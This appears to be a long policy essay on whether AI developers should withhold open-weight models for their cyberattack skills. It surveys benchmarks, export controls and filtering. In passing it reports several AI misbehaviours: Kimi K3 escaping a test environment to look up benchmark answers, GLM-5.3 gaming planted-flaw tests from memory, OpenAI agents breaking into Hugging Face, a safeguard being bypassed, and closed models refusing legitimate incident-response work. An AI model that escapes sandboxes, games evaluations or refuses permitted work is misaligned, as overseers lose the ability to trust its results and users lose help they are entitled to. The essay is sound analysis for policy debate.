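1. People can repair software. A company can write a patch once and send it to every customer, which nobody can do for a human body. The signatories of an industry letter in July 2026 wrote that open models allow vulnerabilities to be "discovered and remediated across many teams".
2. Defenders need models as strong as the ones attackers use. In the signatories' words, they "need access to models with comparable capabilities".
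3. Attackers who cannot get one model will use another. The security engineer Niels Provos (2026), in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, writes that an export control on one model "leaves the capability untouched for anyone who downloads open weights".
4. Dependence on a few closed suppliers is itself dangerous. The signatories call those suppliers "single points of failure".

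Conclusion: withholding a model because of its cyber skills takes more from defenders than from attackers, so those skills alone do not justify it.

#### The industry letter

The letter is dated 24 July 2026, and the original in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the security company CrowdStrike and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land gives a figure of 77, which probably includes some companies that joined after the launch. The letter's host page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Lambert's newsletter had joined by then, but Anthropic did not sign.

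Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject prohibition. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to head off restrictions by the US government. A letter with that purpose is limited evidence about voluntary withholding, because a company can consistently oppose a ban and still decide that one of its own models is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI signed the letter while keeping its most capable models closed.

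Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and closed developers would face less low-priced competition if governments banned those models. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused leading closed developers of wanting such a ban, according to PPC Land. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't make the claims false.

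One of the letter's arguments has little to do with cyberattacks, because it concerns flaws in the models themselves. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and improve, and predict that a broad community will find vulnerabilities in the models and develop safeguards. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation made a similar point in reply to Princen, saying that people can fix flaws that they can see. But the danger of cyberattacks comes from flaws that a model finds in other people's software, such as a utility's remote-access program, and inspecting the model's weights doesn't repair those. An attacker can also avoid any improved safeguards by keeping the old version of the model.

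Amodei challenged the claim that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. According to PPC Land, he thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone to weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. That example is of little use for a decision on cyber grounds alone, because millions of computers can install the same patch within days, much faster than people could be protected from a virus. If anything, the comparison suggests that cyberattacks are the easier problem. The difficulty, as at the water utility, is getting operators to install the patch.

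#### Whether attackers have other options

Provos wrote his essay in June, mainly to warn businesses against depending on AI companies whose prices, rules and models can change without notice. His evidence on cyberattacks comes from his own search for vulnerabilities. He ran open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.1, inside a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps), and they found new vulnerabilities from start to finish. He concludes that the capability lies in the harness rather than in any single frontier model. Aspen Digital adds that he reproduced findings by Mythos with weaker closed models from Anthropic, although a flaw is easier to find when you know someone has already found it.

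A group of security leaders made a related argument that month in a letter to the US government, describing models of Mythos's class as good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising vulnerabilities (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, granted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing working exploits. Attackers therefore have better substitutes for a model that finds flaws than for one that turns them into exploits. A specialist like Provos, unlike a beginner, can also build a harness that makes up for a weaker model.

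Some of the proposed substitutes also fall short because they are closed models. Provos notes that people can get OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find bugs too, but OpenAI can log their activity and ban them. Attackers who want to work in private need an open-weight substitute, so the argument from substitution is much stronger for a developer that publishes the fifth open-weight model of a given strength than for one that publishes the first.

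In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) doubts that closed models give much protection. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers who studied the case found that the attacker usually gave vague, unskilled instructions and the model supplied the missing details. Uren argues that no safeguard can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security work without information about the user's intent.

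Saxe and Uren disagree about how much surveillance deters attackers. Saxe thinks fear of leaving a record has limited criminals' use of AI. But the hacker Uren describes edited his own CV on the server he was using for attacks, and does not seem to have worried much about leaving records. One careless hacker is not enough to tell us how more cautious criminals behave, but the case weakens the assumption that closed models are safe.

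Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. His main evidence is how fast open-weight models are improving. He accepts that attackers cannot yet just ask one to run a whole campaign, and says the models mostly speed up the work of experts. His argument is persuasive against withholding weights permanently, but weaker against delaying their release, because the preparations he recommends will take time.

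Saxe, who gives the clearest account of what attackers gain from open weights, also opposes restrictions. He wants defenders to adopt AI faster, even if that sometimes lets attackers reach closed models too. Aspen Digital concludes that the government should give defenders models, harnesses and training. Both think restrictions will slow defenders down without holding attackers back.

This conclusion is in tension with the argument from substitution. If older open-weight models in a good harness can do most of what a new model can do, publishing the new model adds little for either attackers or defenders. Anyone who argues that attackers gain almost nothing from a release while defenders gain a great deal has to identify a difference between the two groups. Aspen Digital suggests that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and more people, but adds that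 none of these advantages works automatically.

#### The risk of relying on closed models

Provos's strongest example of a single point of failure is Anthropic's Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, after researchers reportedly bypassed a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Aspen Digital. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks over a dispute it had no part in.

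The episode is a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing the model with the most dangerous cyber skills. A bank that wants an assistant nobody can switch off may be satisfied with a model that is poor at writing exploits, but security teams need one with stronger cyber skills. When agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help with the investigation, and Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

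The programmer antirez ranks open weights as the mildest of AI's risks. He thinks the first serious incident is likely to happen inside a closed developer's laboratory while employees are testing a new model. The intrusion at Hugging Face makes this plausible. But criminals using downloaded weights are a separate danger, and proof that laboratory accidents are serious does not make that danger smaller.

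### Acting only after a serious attack

Alexander thinks open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run, but he opposes acting against them in advance. He argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters and overreact after the first one, so campaigners should use their limited influence on dangers where waiting for the first incident would be too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among those dangers, but not hacking. If criminals use open models for attacks, he expects "some number of billions of dollars in damage", lawsuits, panic and then a ban. He also accepts that defenders with AI might prevent most of the damage.

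Alexander would accept billions of dollars in losses to avoid a political fight that he expects to lose and to give open weights a chance. That is several times the $500 million threshold in SB 1047, although he has in mind losses spread over many companies, which might not count as one series of attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill's supporters wanted to prevent a loss of $500 million, so his disagreement with them is partly about values.

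Another problem with his plan is that a ban after the first serious attack could stop developers from publishing stronger models but could not recall the model used in that attack. The plan works only if the world can indefinitely tolerate every model released before the ban.

### Lambert's reconsideration

Lambert was less certain in April than the word "fearmongering" in his article's title suggests. He called it "a total blessing" that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months. He recalled that alarm about open weights had risen and faded after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he objected to relying on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure. But he found the danger from Mythos far more tangible than the danger from those earlier models. He accepted that cyber abuse might be a "red line" above which publishing weights becomes morally grey, and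 asked how much the software industry could fix during months of private access to Mythos.

By early October he was more confident. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Mythos itself had leaked in April, he wrote, the world "would have been more or less fine". Attacks would have increased faster, he thought, but without a sudden jump. He added that the critics of open weights had made a testable prediction of unprecedented harm and looked likely to be wrong.

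A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, including one in GitLab, a widely used service for storing and managing code, and people called it "Black October". At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how everyone works with software. He gave more credit to the people who had soberly predicted a new era of instability, and admitted he was nervous.

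He largely stood by the rest. Technology companies were having to work much harder to keep their customers secure, but he did not think public infrastructure was going down. A report had described the specialists who respond to cyberattacks as strained, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He gave the Binance theft little weight because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being robbed. He also cited a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit that could expose Firefox users' files, but wrote that an attacker with such an exploit still has several more steps to complete.

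Neither the October disclosures nor the quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 is clear evidence for either side. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw and reported it, as defenders with better tools would do. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave its developer no record, so there might be little public evidence of their work even if they were active that month.

Lambert's view that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been fine has a further problem. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws for months. If little went wrong in September, that could be because these models are less dangerous than people feared, or because the delay worked. Only the first explanation would support Lambert's view, and the experience with GLM-5.3 doesn't show which is right.

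### The factual disagreements

Much of the dispute is over six questions of fact, and the answers depend on one another. Even frequent and costly attacks with open-weight models would not justify withholding a new model if an equally capable one were already available to download. Strong cyber skills also matter less if operators patch flaws before attackers can exploit them.

| Question | Answer that would support withholding | Answer that would support publishing |
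|---|---|---|
| Capability | An open-weight model can write working exploits and carry out most of an attack for someone with little skill | The model still needs an expert and a specialised harness |
| Real use | Attackers use open-weight models to do things they could not do before | Attackers mainly use other tools, or only work a little faster |
| Size of damage | Attacks stop critical services or cause losses near $500 million | Losses are smaller, or consist mostly of scattered attacks on ordinary businesses |
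| Patching | Important systems remain exposed for months after a patch appears | Operators close most of the dangerous flaws before attackers reach them |
| Defenders' access | Defenders can get the help they need from closed models | Closed models refuse legitimate work, or become unavailable when defenders need them |
| Substitution | No available open-weight model has similar cyber skills | Attackers can already download an equally useful model |

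## Testing, delay and reduced capability as alternatives to withholding

Developers have less restrictive options than permanently withholding a model's weights. They can have the model tested before release, reduce its cyber capabilities, or delay its release and warn people in the meantime. An alternative is worth choosing if it protects the public nearly as well as withholding and burdens legitimate users less.

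### Testing before release

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for testing in a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied that this would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang would download the weights despite the ban. He proposed mandatory testing for both open and closed models instead, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt start-ups' and universities' weaker models.

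Amodei accepts that open weights may carry more risk, but he thinks tests should establish whether a particular model does. He also wants tests to settle his dispute with the industry letter over who gains more from broad access. That dispute would be hard to settle by testing, because testers can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network, but not how quickly thousands of utilities will install patches once everyone has the model.

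Amodei's post also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer can't fix the problem, it has to withhold the weights or publish them anyway. Testing is therefore mainly a way to choose which models to withhold. It still preserves much of the benefit of open release, because the public gets every model that passes. Amodei would test for biological and alignment risks as well as cyber risks, and he ranks all three below his main worry, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States.

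Testing can fit into a release schedule, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested its cyber skills. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Moonshot then published the weights on schedule.

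But a preliminary test within eleven days can miss problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 came under scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then anyone could download the weights. Amodei adds that testing would be effective only if it were global and even the Chinese Communist Party took part. He thinks this may be possible because China also wants to prevent biological attacks with AI. Cooperation between governments on cyber tests is less certain, since their own intelligence services want the same skills.

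Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In high-stakes fields, a developer might give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A security company could then run a strong model privately without the weights becoming public. But weights are easy to copy. If a developer gives them to 200 verified companies and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one does.

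### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. The model is a version of K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Post-training is the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. As Moonshot increased post-training, the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

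Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security-related material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final practice. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks. Because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, this could only limit what the model learned later and did not erase what K3 had already learned.

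The company measured the effect with its own test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that lets it run arbitrary code. The test therefore measures how well a model turns a known flaw into an exploit, and gives little evidence of whether it would have found the flaw by itself.

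| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages, all five of which fit a test of 21 tasks. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but then every score would be a multiple of one twenty-first only by coincidence. If there are 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the cyber data, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

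Even if the difference is real, it is small. Without the data removal, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reduced that by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker can also use an exploit for any of several flaws. If the scores carried over to real targets and a gang tried three unrelated flaws, it would have a 99.3% chance of getting at least one working exploit with the released model, and a 99.9% chance with the version without the data removal.

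Fine-tuning might also restore some of the lost skill. There is plenty of public material on vulnerabilities to train on, and Moonshot's licence allows fine-tuning, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It would take a lot of hardware, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 in compressed form, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A hobbyist could not run the model at home, but a state or a rich criminal group could rent the machines. Nobody seems to have measured how much skill fine-tuning would recover, or how much it would cost.

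Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. No one had independently verified the company's figures when The Indian Express reported them in October, and no outsider appears to have tested the released model's cyber skills since. Outsiders did test K3's cyber skills before its weights came out, although K3 was a much weaker model.

Moonshot seems to have removed the data almost entirely on cyber grounds, since it left the model's other abilities in place and published the weights. Ding and Anderson link the reduced cyber skills of recent Chinese models to the draft export controls of 16 October, but Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week later. It could hardly have filtered the data and retrained such a large model in that time, so it probably made the decision earlier.

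Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where it could cause real harm. That suggests Tencent regards cyberattacks as the more immediate danger. Without scores for Hy4 before and after the change, it is impossible to judge how much protection the change gives.

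### Moonshot's release rule

Besides citing a test score, Moonshot defends the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it counts closed models as part of that frontier. According to Maier, the company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The public scores are consistent with this. IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but doesn't say who ran the test. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 91.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. If the set-up was similar to the one used in July, K3.1 Pro roughly matched the average score of the leading US models from three months earlier.

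This is a lenient safety rule, however. Open-weight models normally trail closed ones anyway, by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests and by less in 2026, so requiring a developer to stay behind the frontier would rarely stop a release. The rule also treats closed models as if attackers could use them freely. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 by 20 percentage points, which may be a large increase in what criminals can run without supervision. DeepSeek's policy is stricter here because it also compares each new model with the strongest open-weight one.

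Closed models also keep improving. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Still, a developer that followed Moonshot's rule could now publish a model with GPT-6 Astra's skill at this task, since a closed model already does it faster and more cheaply. The rule would allow this even if companies had become no better at defending their networks in the meantime.

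### Why cyber skills are hard to remove

Cyber skills are probably harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biological weapons. To help someone weaponise a virus, a model needs particular facts, many from a specialist literature. A developer can leave out much of that material without making the model worse at writing software or summarising contracts. Exploits depend mostly on ordinary programming knowledge, such as how programs use memory and how to work out why someone else's code fails. If a developer removed all of that knowledge, programmers would have no use for the model.

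A model can also make up for missing facts by experimenting. If an exploit crashes, the model can read the error and try again within seconds, whereas a failed laboratory experiment may waste a week. Moonshot's figures fit this explanation. Even without the security data, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, most likely because of general coding practice.

Filtering also takes these skills away from defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that are rarely reviewed. The better its filtering works, the weaker that argument becomes. Withholding also deprives defenders of these skills, but filtering at least leaves the public with a good general model.

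Modular training, which trains a model so that a dangerous skill sits mostly in a separate part of the weights, might reduce this cost. A developer could train one model, keep that part on its own service for vetted security teams, and publish the rest. Amodei mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, and called such methods promising. For cyber skills, the difficulty is much the same as with filtering. If writing exploits uses the same knowledge as fixing bugs, the two skills may not separate cleanly. People with the published weights could also try to train the missing part back in.

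Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on this approach, though they write that critics complain it damages useful abilities or is easy to get round. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing cyber material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no method could eliminate the risk. Li's assessment seems fair if the reduction is substantial, but Moonshot's looks too small to replace withholding a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

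### Delay and warnings

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights instead of reducing the model's cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that, before publishing the weights, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This decision, too, was based mainly on cyber concerns.

For the flaws that Z.ai reported, a delay protects about as well as withholding if the owners repair them before the weights are released, and legitimate users wait only a few weeks. But Z.ai waited about a month at most. That may be long enough for a software maker to write a patch, but it is often too short for customers to install it. The utility in the earlier example would have needed three more months. Z.ai also could not warn people about flaws it hadn't looked for, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to search other software.

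A longer delay would help more, but only if someone used it to fix software flaws. A developer could give the model to companies that make widely used software and publish the weights once those companies have fixed the most serious flaws. Setting a release date in advance is simpler, but the date wouldn't depend on how much of the repair work is finished.

Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model in November without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson discuss this alongside the reduced cyber skills of other Chinese models, but they quote no reason from Alibaba. They report that Alibaba's recent models have weaker offensive abilities. If the flagship is one of these, cyber risk is a less convincing reason for keeping its weights private. Alibaba may want customers to pay for access, as observers suspected when it kept its best model closed in the spring, or it may be cautious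 about the proposed export rules. Its decision is therefore poor evidence that any company has permanently withheld weights because of the risk of cyberattacks.

### Export controls and other government measures

China's draft export controls would give the state a say in some of these decisions. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry's spokesperson warned that the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government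 systems.

A separate entry covers the weights of large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export them if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports another condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

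None of these conditions singles out skill at cyberattacks. DeepSeek has no model above 2 trillion parameters, yet its V4.1-Flash did better than the much larger K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test. The top-ten condition might cover V4.1-Flash, but the size condition has the same weakness that Newsom saw in SB 1047. ChinaTalk interprets the entry on large models mainly as protection for intellectual property, so only the entries on cyber technology, which it interprets mainly as protection for the state, rest on cyber grounds.

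The draft would also do little to stop developers from publishing weights. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI, so companies could export almost as soon as they file. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models over the internet, because the ministry doesn't count that as exporting the model.

If officials treat a general-purpose model that can write exploits as malicious-code technology, the export ban could force developers to withhold it, since automatic licences don't cover banned technology. If they apply the ban only to specialised tools, a model like K3.1 Pro could be published after a routine filing.

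Developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reported that the consultation was due to close on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a proposal that month.

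American officials had concerns other than cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Constantin, the White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Both complaints are about how Chinese companies build their models, and would apply equally to a model with no cyber skills. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did follow a cyber concern, but both models were closed.

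Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and distillation, mainly to keep authoritarian governments behind the United States. He thinks chip controls would also reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing the training of powerful models outside US jurisdiction. If he is right, defenders would have more time to prepare before open-weight models caught up. But chip controls are an imprecise way to prevent cyberattacks, because they would slow harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones.

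## How well open-weight models find and exploit vulnerabilities

In 2024, open-weight models gave hackers little help. Meta tested its Llama 3 models that year with CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests. In one trial, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking exercises with and without the largest model, and the model made no statistically significant difference to their results. In another, the models had to attack a simulated network by themselves, and they could map it but failed to break in.

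OpenAI's August 2025 test of a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was also reassuring. Even after training on hacking challenges, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and rated below its "High" level of cyber risk.

Open-weight models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to what they can do now. Newer tests measure three abilities: finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for a known one, and carrying out a whole attack. Open-weight models do best when the target is small or somebody has already located the flaw, and worst in long attacks and in research on real, complicated systems.

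### Finding vulnerabilities

Some of the best results for open-weight models come from A Security, an Israeli company. It built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran seven models inside the same program, which gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 12, as did the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Security created the applications for the test, so the models could not have memorised them. But because the models were given leads, the test mostly measured whether they could confirm a suspected flaw, which is easier than noticing one in a large body of code. A Security also did not test any Anthropic models.

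*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) describes a test closer to ordinary security work. Their company, Hacktron, had eight models search Fider, a small web application, for 15 real flaws that its maintainers had already fixed. The maintainers published the patches after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the models had no internet access. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, but the gap was "narrow and closing fast". Hacktron has a reason to welcome this result, because it wants alternatives to closed models, which might refuse security work.

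Real systems are much harder to attack. The security company Irregular tests this with FrontierCyber, a set of tasks in which models look for new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 made progress on these tasks but had no verified successes, and that GLM-5.2 had also failed to turn its research into a confirmed breach. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's closed model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Even the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

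Remembering code from training can make a model look better at finding vulnerabilities than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change, but that doesn't help it find a flaw that has been there from the start. Irregular has seen closed models use memory in the same way, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

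Z.ai's own evidence that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models comes from the CyberGym benchmark. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberGym usually gives a model a description of a known flaw and requires it to make the program crash. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this is different from finding the flaw. CyberGym's researchers also produced 759 crashes that might have revealed new flaws, but checking them by hand confirmed only 9 zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. An attacker would have to do this checking too.

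### Writing exploits

The most useful comparison of exploit writing comes from ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, as an attacker would with an n-day, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per vulnerability, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

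Although Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. The leading US models averaged 20. K3 produced many promising crashes, but an attacker relying on it alone would not have had a finished exploit.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for this weakness. An American official accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for exploits, so those outputs would contain few examples of them. If this is correct, the classifiers also slowed the spread of exploit-writing skills to open-weight models, but probably not for long, since later models learned to write exploits through practice.

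| Open-weight model | Announced | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 74.7% | Unknown |

The last two scores are less certain because neither comes from a government institute. The test set-ups also differ. GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4% in CAISI's own test, published two weeks before the joint one. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai counted a milestone if the model reached it in any of three revisions of a task, which can only raise the score. But such differences are much too small to explain a rise of 50 percentage points in four months.

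CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both from April. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have passed GPT-5.5 and come close to Mythos Preview within about four months, though Mythos 5 scored much higher, at 78.0%. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos is roughly right for exploit writing if he meant the April preview.

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly the skill can appear. Its score more than doubled although Z.ai left the base model unchanged, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it improved at building exploits more than its designers intended. A developer that tests a model early in post-training could therefore badly underestimate the capability of the version it publishes.

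### Carrying out a whole attack

AISI's main test of a whole attack is a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route from the first foothold to the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading US models step 28.5.

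K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. That is too few attempts to estimate its success rate precisely, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts.

Small improvements in reliability greatly increase a model's chance of finishing an attack this long. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, it will finish all 32 steps in 3% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish in 19% of attempts, and at 98% in about half. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation helps explain how a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing regularly without a dramatic change in skill.

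Models made the same progress, from a lower starting point, on Irregular's multistage scenarios, which draw on real incidents. GLM-5.2 solved none of them, while GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, suggested a smaller gap. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives overall, and a DeepSeek model met 73%. In one scenario, the models had to enter a company's network through its public website. In a harder one, they had to break into one company and use its network to reach another. Wired reported on the test in November 2026, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises the results.

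The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are a simple average of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% against 75%. Vals gave credit for each objective, so a model could meet most of them without completing the attack.

### What a good harness adds

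The program around a model, called a harness, can change these results. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes 59 security challenges from the company Graphistry. GLM-5.2 solved 28, as many as some closed models in ordinary set-ups, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's harness. According to the article, a comparison by another company, Semgrep, did not test the models alone, because the higher-scoring system used a workflow built for the task.

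A harness can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared two open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. An attacker's best tool may therefore be more capable than any single model's score suggests.

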